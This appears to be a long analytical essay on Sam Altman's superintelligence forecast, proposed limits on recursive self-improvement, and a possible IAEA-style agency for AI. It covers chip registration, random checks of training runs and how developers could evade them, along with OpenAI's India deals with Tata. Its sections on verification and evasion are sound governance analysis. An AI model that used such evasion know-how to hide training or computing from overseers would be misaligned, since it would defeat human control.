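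In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal as it stands, because each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough. It is too harsh on the idea, though, since a limit that can rise is still a limit if somebody independent decides when to raise it. Anthropic was more specific that day. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both waits are short, but outsiders can at least ask whether Anthropic kept to them.

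Altman extended the idea to self-improvement on The a16z Show, a podcast released on 6 December. He said that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", and that the process would need limits on "how fast and how far" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described himself as a natural accelerationist who had regretfully come to support a cap. He did not expect the cap to be permanent, because he thought people would get smarter too.

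### Do limits contradict wide access?

A government could limit how capable the best AI may become and still want every citizen to have the strongest permitted model. The limit would also allow the time needed for iterative deployment.

A cap might even spread power more evenly, because it would let others catch up with a company whose private system is far ahead. Public access to older models does not remove that company's advantage. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the podcast, Altman similarly linked keeping people in control of the future with keeping any single model, company or person from holding too much power. He saw both as ways to prevent a severe imbalance.

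To work, the cap has to cover models that companies train and use privately. If it applied only to released models, the public would be kept below the limit while laboratories exceeded it, and power would become more concentrated. Open models are harder to cap because enforcement would require the authority to stop people from training or publishing their own, which would restrict access.

Who sets the cap matters just as much. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. If the leading laboratories set the cap among themselves, a few companies would decide how intelligent everyone else's AI could be, and they might also break competition law. Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that rivals can discuss safety, and Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of that kind in 2004.

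Limits can therefore complete Altman's case for wide access if they apply to the laboratories' private models and the public has a real part in setting them. When the two aims conflict, he now seems to put limits first, though in February he had called wide access the only safe path. On the podcast, his hosts asked about Amodei's proposal that laboratories release models to the public before using them to train better ones. Altman shared the goal but said that limits on self-improvement mattered more "than just saying that everybody gets to use the models" first.

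## What a body like the IAEA could do for AI

Limits on AI need somebody outside the laboratories to check them. At the end of his New Delhi speech, Altman said that safeguards were urgent and that the world "may need something like the IAEA", according to Digital Watch's transcript. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Altman particularly wanted an AI version to respond quickly when circumstances changed, but he did not say what it would inspect or who would enforce its findings.

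### The 2023 proposal

Altman had been more specific in May 2023, in an essay on governing superintelligence that he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever. They proposed an international authority over any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and require audits. It could also restrict how widely developers deployed their systems and set security levels. Projects well below the threshold would need no licences or audits. They wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

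In a 2023 essay, Altman and Brockman expected such an agency to be reached in stages. Companies would voluntarily adopt some of the rules it might one day impose, and individual countries could then implement them. The essay also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year, backed by the new agency. Altman and Brockman revived this idea when they proposed limits in November 2026.

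The same essay argued against trying to stop superintelligence, partly because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime". But an agency that audits every project above a threshold would have to find them all, which would take much of the same surveillance. The better argument for audits is that a laboratory has less reason to hide if it can pass an audit and continue its work than if it faces a ban.

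Altman still favoured an agency like the IAEA in October 2026, when he described it to OpenAI's staff as one of three possible futures, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese summary by 龙, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, gives the details. In another future, the laboratories would merge into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, an idea Altman credited to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, one company would reach recursive self-improvement first and use its wealth to deprive everyone else of chips, which Altman called obviously bad. He said OpenAI would have to choose which path to push for within a year, but that for now it could not give ground to its competitors.

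### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA dates from 1957. Most of its inspections follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and agrees to let the agency check.

A country that joins signs a safeguards agreement and gives the agency a list of its nuclear material, along with the design of each plant that handles it. From then on it keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and reports what comes in and goes out. Inspectors visit to weigh the material, take samples, and put seals and cameras on what is in storage. They then compare their measurements with the books:

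*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and has 541 left, 9 kg is missing. That is more than the 8 kg the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for some waste in manufacturing; the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg. The agency aims to detect a loss of this size within about a month, because a country that already had the material could build a weapon in weeks.

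The missing 9 kg might also be a measurement error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Weighing alone cannot show whether someone has taken material, which is why seals and cameras matter so much at large plants.

Inspectors also can't use accounts to find material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can choose to sign. It gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take swabs to test for traces of uranium and plutonium.

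When inspectors find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board can tell the country to correct the breach and can also report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA cannot force a country to comply, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions.

### What an AI agency would count

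Each step has a possible counterpart in AI:

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A state signs a safeguards agreement | A state agrees to admit inspectors to data centres on its territory |
| Declare | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | AI chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Check | Weighing, samples, seals and cameras | Chip counts, records of what chips have done, tests of finished models |
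| Raise the alarm | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 goes missing | An undeclared training run above a set size, or a dangerous test result |
| Enforce | Board of Governors, then Security Council | A similar board, with power to restrict deployment or the supply of chips |

Chips would be easier to declare than training runs or models. They are solid objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them exactly, which nobody can do with plutonium dissolved in acid. A training run leaves only the traces that somebody records, and a finished model is a file. An agency would therefore probably start with chips, use them to find out about training runs, and test the models from the largest runs. OpenAI said in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way".

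The agency would also need a threshold for training compute, like the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. In 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A training run of that size would take about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

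That is only about 0.05 per cent of the AI chips the world will have at the end of 2026, counted in H100 equivalents. At two thirds of a kilowatt each, the chips would draw about 19 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. Satellite images and electricity bills can reveal the gigawatt sites leading companies are building, but this one could easily go unnoticed.

### Verifying what chips do

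Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model, describes one way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask the developer to explain their fingerprints, and then rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model would have fingerprints it could not explain.

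Random checks are powerful because the number required depends on the share of chips that are breaking the rules, and hardly at all on how many chips there are. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a secret run, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a prohibited run used 1 per cent of a site's chips, 300 checks would catch it about 95 per cent of the time, whether the site had 100,000 chips or a million. Catching a run that used 29,000 of the world's 57 million chips with the same likelihood would take about 6,000 checks, which a modest agency could manage.

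This works only if the records haven't been falsified and every chip is on the list, so Shavit's scheme also includes monitoring the chip supply chain. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), propose checking where chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. That wouldn't identify the building, but it could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is in another part of the world.

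Undeclared chips are a problem. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, in breach of American export controls. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, which would be enough for several simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

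The most thorough study of the whole verification problem is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Some rely on security features in the chips or on separate devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that much of the technology does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined attacker. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, had working tools such as scales and Geiger counters from the start.

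Inspectors would also have to monitor how trained models are used. Much of an AI company's computing power goes to running finished models, and in recursive self-improvement many of those models would be doing research. An agency that looked only for large training runs could miss the activity that worries Altman and Pachocki most. Inspectors would have to ask what the models were working on, and companies and armies would be much more reluctant to reveal that than the number of chips they own.

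### Copies and better algorithms

Even if the agency can count chips and check training runs, it cannot recall a model that has leaked. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. By contrast, stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, and the thief cannot make more plutonium by copying it.

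The usual reply is that running a model still takes chips. A thief who runs a stolen copy on a few dozen chips can get dangerous advice from it, but can't run the millions of automated workers that could change the balance of power between countries. Controls on chips therefore work much better against a rival superpower than against a small group that wants to make a pathogen.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Epoch AI's researchers and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs 29,000 H100s today will need about 3,600 in two years and 160 in five. An inspector would be very unlikely to find 160 chips in a warehouse. The IAEA has never faced a similar problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb has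 changed little in 80 years.

An agency could lower its threshold every year, but it would soon have to inspect universities. It could instead accept that older abilities will spread and monitor only the most advanced models, which will always come from the largest data centres. The second policy seems better, as long as everyone understands that it only provides time to build defences. A model that can help somebody start a pandemic will be just as capable in 2031, when many more people can afford to train one.

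### The chip factories

The best reason to think an AI agency could work is that few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips designed outside China, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory. Nuclear inspectors lack this advantage because many countries mine uranium.

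Rapid growth in chip production would also help, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If an agency began registering new chips in January 2027 and production continued on its recent trend, the register would cover about 84 per cent of the world's AI processing power by the end of 2028, even if no older chips were ever found. But each year of delay would leave a much larger stock of chips unregistered.

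China could undo this advantage. Huawei already designs AI chips, and Chinese factories make them. These chips are fewer and worse than TSMC's, but an agency that could not enter the factories would miss a growing number of them. It would need China's agreement to enter, and China would presumably want inspectors in American data centres in return.

### Companies, states and the five exceptions

Private companies run many of the world's nuclear power stations, and the IAEA deals with them through the state, which is responsible for everything on its territory. The United States could answer for OpenAI in the same way. This makes it less important that, as critics of the comparison often point out, companies lead in AI whereas governments led in nuclear weapons.

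The bigger problem is which states the IAEA inspects. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept full safeguards, and they admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they choose to offer. The system mainly keeps other countries from catching up. An AI agency would have to focus on the leading countries instead, without the IAEA's exemptions, because the most dangerous projects are in the United States, with China behind it.

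Arms control between the superpowers may therefore be a better precedent. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, including sites with deployed missiles. The inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, so the precedent also shows that such arrangements can lapse. But for nine years two hostile countries let each other's officers count warheads, which were at least as secret as anything in a data centre.

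Countries without nuclear weapons also got help with civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. The obvious equivalent for AI is access to chips and the best models. The United States has attached safeguards to nuclear exports since the 1950s and could do the same with AI. At the summit, it announced money and technical help for countries that import American AI, but didn't ask for anything like inspections in return.

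### How fast an agency can act

Altman asked for a body that could respond rapidly, and the IAEA is a discouraging model for that. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the council first imposed sanctions that December, 52 months after the plant was revealed. If the length of task AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would double about 14 times in that period.

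Most of the delay was diplomatic. Inspectors were in Natanz within six months, but governments spent years negotiating over how to respond. To act faster, an AI agency would therefore need rules that take effect without a new vote. For example, states could agree in advance that a laboratory must pause any undeclared training run as soon as inspectors report it, leaving any arguments until afterwards.

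Chips could also enforce a rule directly by shutting down unless an authority renewed their licence. Enforcement would be quick, but whoever controlled the licences could switch off much of the world's AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification itself needs protection against abuse and the concentration of power. Altman fears centralised control, so he would presumably have to oppose letting any single country control the licences. Requiring several rival governments to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder but enforcement slower.

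### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The day after Altman's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser and head of the American delegation, rejected any such body. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said on Friday 20 February, shortly before governments were due to issue a joint statement (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear power but drew the opposite lesson. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he warned that fear could leave AI's promise unrealised, as it had nuclear power's for decades. He also said that centralising AI in the name of safety increased the danger of its use for "tyrannical control". Altman feared the same outcome but thought an international agency could help prevent it. Kratsios wanted each country to make its own rules, preferably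 sector by sector.

Public fear did hold back nuclear power in many countries, but the IAEA is weak evidence for his case. Its inspections made it easier for countries to sell reactors to one another, because sellers had some assurance that buyers would not use them for weapons.

The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact on 21 February. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists China, the European Union and Britain among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later total of 91. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States had refused to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris.

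Washington could sign the declaration because it was voluntary. Its seven themes include wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, economic growth and science. CADE describes a platform for sharing experience of using AI for social inclusion, a workforce development playbook, and voluntary principles on efficient AI. The signatories also stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, contrasts with the focus on safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. None of this brought inspections closer. Fortune (2026) judged that the week produced a lot of investment but fewer binding commitments.

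Other governments kept discussing global rules. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide system, according to Brookings (2026). Meanwhile, the United States used its year as chair of the G20, the group of large economies, to promote a different approach. On 2 September, a G20 meeting in North Carolina produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), which opens with productivity and economic growth. That week, all G20 members, including China and Russia, also backed principles that advise against creating new agencies to regulate AI.

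### The White House accord

Four weeks later, after AI models had repeatedly broken into other companies' systems, President Trump accepted that the industry needed some common rules. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. Brockman signed for OpenAI.

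*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive all their reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

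The accord resembles the first stage of OpenAI's 2023 plan, in which companies voluntarily follow rules that an agency might later impose. It includes audits but has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord's auditors report to the board of the company they are auditing, whereas IAEA inspectors work for an agency that answers to many governments and can report a country to the Security Council.

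The accord leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would support independent evaluators inside the laboratories. According to 龙, the three companies disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others. Even if it does its own testing, it will be a body that the companies created for themselves, with no Chinese laboratory among its founders.

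### Britain's compact

Britain takes over as chair of the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to reach a stronger agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he first said so in September, when he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

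Burnham relied on a letter he had received the day before from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute thought AI could outrun people's ability to control it but was highly uncertain. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister asks MPs to treat the day as the start of a new conversation about AI.

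Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The independent checks come closest to the IAEA-like agency Altman suggested, but Burnham has not said who would carry them out or whether they would cover how many chips a country has. His office said he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis and would speak to Altman within days.

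The compact needs both the United States and China, the leading AI powers. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control but needs both countries to take part. China has signed every recent text mentioned here, so it is not obviously the obstacle, though none of those texts would have given foreigners access to a Chinese data centre. The American government rejected global governance outright in February and has not announced a change of position. It may find a compact easier to accept if national governments do the checking and share the results, much as the White House accord leaves checking to companies and their auditors.

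The timetable is also tight. G20 leaders will not meet under Burnham until November 2027, three months before the two years in Altman's forecast end, and Burnham admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. An AI agency that took as long to set up after Altman's speech would open in September 2029.

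## OpenAI's business in India and its interest in the forecast

Altman had also come to New Delhi to do business. On 18 February, the day before his speech, OpenAI launched OpenAI for India, a programme of partnerships with Indian companies and universities (OpenAI, 2026). Its main partner is Tata Group, a conglomerate that owns most of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which writes and runs software for companies around the world.

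In the speech, Altman said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week and that more than a third of them were students. He also called India the fastest-growing market for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ChatGPT then had close to 900 million weekly users worldwide, so about one in nine was in India. TechCrunch's *India has 100M weekly active ChatGPT users, Sam Altman says* ranked the country second, behind the United States. Pragya Misra, OpenAI's first employee in India, said in Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026) that India was first by November.

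OpenAI's Indian users bring in little money so far. OpenAI sold its cheapest Indian plan for under $5 a month and later made it free for a year. If 5 per cent of 100 million users paid $5 a month, OpenAI would earn $300 million a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it reported for the end of 2025. The larger sums are in sales to companies and governments, which the Tata agreement mostly covered.

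### What Tata and OpenAI agreed

The firmest commitment was for data-centre capacity. OpenAI became the first customer of HyperVault, a business TCS set up in 2025, and will start with 100 megawatts. OpenAI wrote of the "potential" to reach 1 gigawatt and TCS called that an option, so OpenAI did not commit to the full gigawatt. Outlook Business' *OpenAI in Advanced Talks with TCS to Bring “Stargate” Compute to India* had earlier reported negotiations over at least 500 megawatts. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (TechloMedia, *OpenAI Bets Big on India with Tata Data Center Deal*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI would owe if it left early.

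The two companies also described the software deal differently. According to OpenAI, Tata planned to give ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to its employees over several years, beginning with hundreds of thousands at TCS. TCS promised access for "several thousand" Tata employees. Both statements could be true if the smaller number is a first phase. TCS employed 593,798 people at the end of June, according to its *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026), so even 5,000 people would be less than 1 per cent of its workforce.

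| Part of the programme | Status in February 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts at HyperVault | Agreed | No public start date |
| Expansion to 1 gigawatt | Option | No sign that OpenAI has used it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex at Tata companies | Planned | No public count of users |
| More than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for universities | Announced with five named institutions | No public count of licences in use |
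| Training and certificates, with TCS as a partner | Announced | No published results |
| Offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru | Planned for 2026 | Open by October |
| OpenAI's "most advanced models" running in India | Promised | Some models available, but not the strongest |

The offices are the clearest success. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's applications technology chief, confirmed them in Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) and said that twice as many Indians were using ChatGPT as a year earlier. In June, Constantin reported in *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director* (2026) that OpenAI had hired the president of Uber India as its first managing director for the country.

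Students make up more than a third of the 100 million users, or at least 33 million people, so the education programme's 100,000 licences would cover only about 0.3 per cent of them. TCS and OpenAI's charitable foundation have a more ambitious target for training. They aim to improve the livelihoods of at least a million young Indians, but have not explained how they will measure an improvement.

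### How much 100 megawatts is

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. The Indian agreement's 100 megawatts would add about 5 per cent to that. If capacity tripled again in 2026, as it had in 2025, 100 megawatts would be less than 2 per cent of the total. At two thirds of a kilowatt per chip, 100 megawatts could power roughly 150,000 H100 equivalents.

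Kotak Neo's *TCS Bets Big on AI Infrastructure* reports that TCS expected to spend about $1 billion per 150 megawatts. At that rate, the first phase would cost about $670 million and the full gigawatt about $6.7 billion. These figures probably exclude the AI chips, which cost far more than the buildings. Stargate, OpenAI's main data-centre programme, began with a budget of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts in the United States, or $5 billion per 100 megawatts.

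In September 2026, HyperVault secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt. The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) puts the investment at up to 700 billion rupees, about $7.4 billion, and reports that HyperVault will build in phases as customers require. The announcement named no customers. TCS had said in October 2025 that building a gigawatt would take five to seven years, so the full gigawatt would be ready in 2030 at the earliest. The Indian expansion therefore gives almost no support to Altman's claim about data centres in 2028.

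### Why the location of a data centre matters

Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within a day. India's looser general privacy law of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. A bank that wants a model to check its payment records for fraud therefore has a good reason to prefer one that runs in India, but a clothing shop may not.

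A company can store a document on a server in Mumbai and still send its contents to Texas for processing whenever an employee asks ChatGPT to summarise it. Nitin Bawankule, who runs OpenAI's sales to Indian companies, said some had held back from using AI for important work because they needed the processing to happen in India, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026). TechCrunch's *OpenAI taps Tata for 100MW AI data center capacity in India* describes local hosting as a way for OpenAI to win such customers.

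Indian banks had a legal way to buy from OpenAI without waiting for the Tata site. In August, Amazon began running two GPT-5.6 models entirely within India, at its own data centres in cities such as Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). OpenAI followed on 12 November with local processing for GPT-6 Luna, though not for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) lists further limits: customers need OpenAI's approval, they cannot use its hosted tools, and the guarantee of local processing excludes system data and other companies' services. The Tata site would give OpenAI more capacity and perhaps better models in India.

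### What India wanted

India's government wanted investment, jobs and cheap access to good models, and it also wanted Indian companies to build their own. In 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme with a budget of about $1.25 billion that rents chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. The programme had about 38,000 chips by the summit, where the Indian company Sarvam AI presented two language models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

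AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, was one of the main topics that week, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI wants to make India central to a $500 billion Stargate AI*. The page links to a report in which the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed that Indian models had beaten OpenAI's and Google's on key benchmarks. A smaller model can do that on tasks such as reading documents in Indian languages, where foreign companies have tried less hard, but this does not mean India could replace the foreign models for research or software.

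Altman's capacity claim gives India a strong reason to want data centres. India has about 17 per cent of the world's people, and so about 17 per cent of human intellectual capacity if everyone has an equal share. If data centres came to hold half the world's intellectual capacity and India hosted 3 per cent of them, its share of the total would fall to 10 per cent. Telangana's chief minister, whose state includes Hyderabad, made a similar point, calling access to computing power a kind of public infrastructure and saying that having it in the state was an advantage.

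But a country can host a data centre without controlling it. OpenAI describes its work with Tata as building "sovereign AI capabilities", and an Indian company will own the buildings, though the American investment firm TPG is a partner in HyperVault. OpenAI will still own the models and decide who may use them. OpenAI's site alone could hold about four times as many chips as the whole IndiaAI Mission had in February, though the comparison is rough because the mission's chips are of many kinds.

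A foreign supplier can cut off an Indian company's services. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended e-mail and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Moving Microsoft's servers to Hyderabad would not have prevented the suspension, because Microsoft controlled the accounts.

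Regulators and lawmakers have long tried to stop foreign technology companies from crushing Indian ones, as Fortune (2024) reported when OpenAI hired Misra to handle its relations with government. But full independence would be very expensive, and a country that refused foreign models until its own caught up would leave its companies with worse tools for years. Buying from several suppliers while funding local models is a reasonable compromise. TCS itself buys from several suppliers, and by July it had also signed agreements with Anthropic, which included 50,000 licences, and with the French company Mistral AI.

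### How the forecast helps OpenAI

Some researchers dismiss predictions of imminent AGI as marketing, and Altman's forecast of superintelligence could be dismissed the same way, since he has a clear motive for making it. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, which would normally give companies a good reason to wait before buying. The best argument against waiting is that something enormous will happen in two years and anyone who waits will be unprepared. Altman made much the same argument at Express Adda against the firm that planned to wait until 2028.

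The forecast matters even more to investors. On 27 February, eight days after the speech, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If investors assume that OpenAI would be worth $300 billion as an ordinary software company and $5 trillion if it builds superintelligence, that valuation implies they see about a 9 per cent chance of superintelligence. Every further 10 percentage points would add $470 billion. The date also matters, because to an investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year, $5 trillion in 2028 is worth three times as much today as $5 trillion in 2036.

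Data-centre builders also have to believe in future demand. Business Standard (2025) reports that TCS and TPG committed 180 billion rupees (about $2 billion) to HyperVault and will borrow more. It describes the venture as TCS's first bet on a business that needs so much capital. INDmoney's *TCS's ₹70,000 Crore AI Data Centre Bet* explains that such businesses depend heavily on keeping their data centres full. If AI disappoints, OpenAI can decline its option on the rest of the gigawatt, and HyperVault will have to find another tenant for whatever it has built.

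In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, which was almost nine times the company's annualised revenue. OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep providing money, and both are more likely if people expect superintelligence.

### What the motive proves

OpenAI's spending on data centres is weak evidence of whether Altman is sincere. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2028 would rent as many data centres as he could. A founder who did not expect it might do the same, because he can gain a great deal from an inflated valuation and, in India, other companies are paying for the buildings.

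On 20 February, the day Altman predicted a faster takeoff, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Many readers took this as a retreat from the earlier figure of $1.4 trillion. The two totals cover different periods, but the new one still averages only about $120 billion a year. The report slightly weakens the case that Altman believed his forecast, but someone who believed it and was short of money might make the same plan.

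Altman's statements from when he had less to sell are more informative. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was running Y Combinator, so he was not a neutral observer, but he had no chatbot to promote. In October 2026 he was still telling OpenAI's staff to prepare for recursive self-improvement. It would be odd to keep up a sales pitch for eleven years, including among colleagues who could see the unreleased models. This is evidence that he believes superintelligence is coming, but much weaker evidence about the date.

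OpenAI's need for money doesn't explain well why Altman's forecast moved earlier. The company was already raising billions in September 2024, when he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and he would have gained from saying two years then. OpenAI needed more money by 2026, which may have made him bolder, but the models had also improved a lot by then.

A purely self-interested speaker can still be right, and the claim is worth checking, but the motive reduces how much Altman's word should count. Suppose a listener starts with a 20 per cent belief in early superintelligence by 2028, and thinks Altman would forecast it 90 per cent of the time if it were coming and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing the forecast should raise that belief to only about 27 per cent. The same forecast from an expert with nothing to gain should raise it from 20 to about 69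 per cent, if the expert would also make a true forecast 90 per cent of the time but a false one just 10 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to give less weight to Altman's testimony, including any based on what he knows about unreleased models, but not to METR's time horizons or a computer-checked proof, which would be the same if OpenAI had nothing to sell.

The sales pitch also depends on OpenAI's superintelligence being the one worth buying, which is not part of the forecast. Anthropic or Google could build superintelligence first, and Altman's prediction would still come true. A customer can accept his timeline and still doubt OpenAI as a supplier, so TCS's agreements with OpenAI's rivals make sense even if the forecast is right.

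## How others answered the forecast

Altman's main rivals were also in New Delhi, but they mostly gave their own dates instead of responding to his. His forecast was closer to that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei than their behavior at the summit suggested. Jett and Perlo (2026) reported in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that the two refused to hold each other's hands when company leaders joined hands with Prime Minister Modi for a photograph.

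### Dates at the summit

Amodei, speaking on the same day as Altman, said AI that surpassed most people at most tasks was only a few years away, according to Outlook Business' *India Has Central Role to Play Amid Challenges Around AI's Potential Misuse* (2026). He calls this "a country of geniuses in a data centre". Business Today (2026) quotes his definition, a set of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that coordinate at superhuman speed. The definition is weaker than the name suggests, since someone can be better than most people at most things without being a genius at any of them.

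Amodei had been bolder at Davos in January, where he said that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, Fortune (2026) reports. That means by January 2028, a month before Altman's two-year forecast ends, and Nobel-level research is close to the research half of Altman's standard. Amodei made his prediction before Altman's speech, so he wasn't echoing Altman, but Anthropic has the same commercial reasons for optimism as OpenAI.

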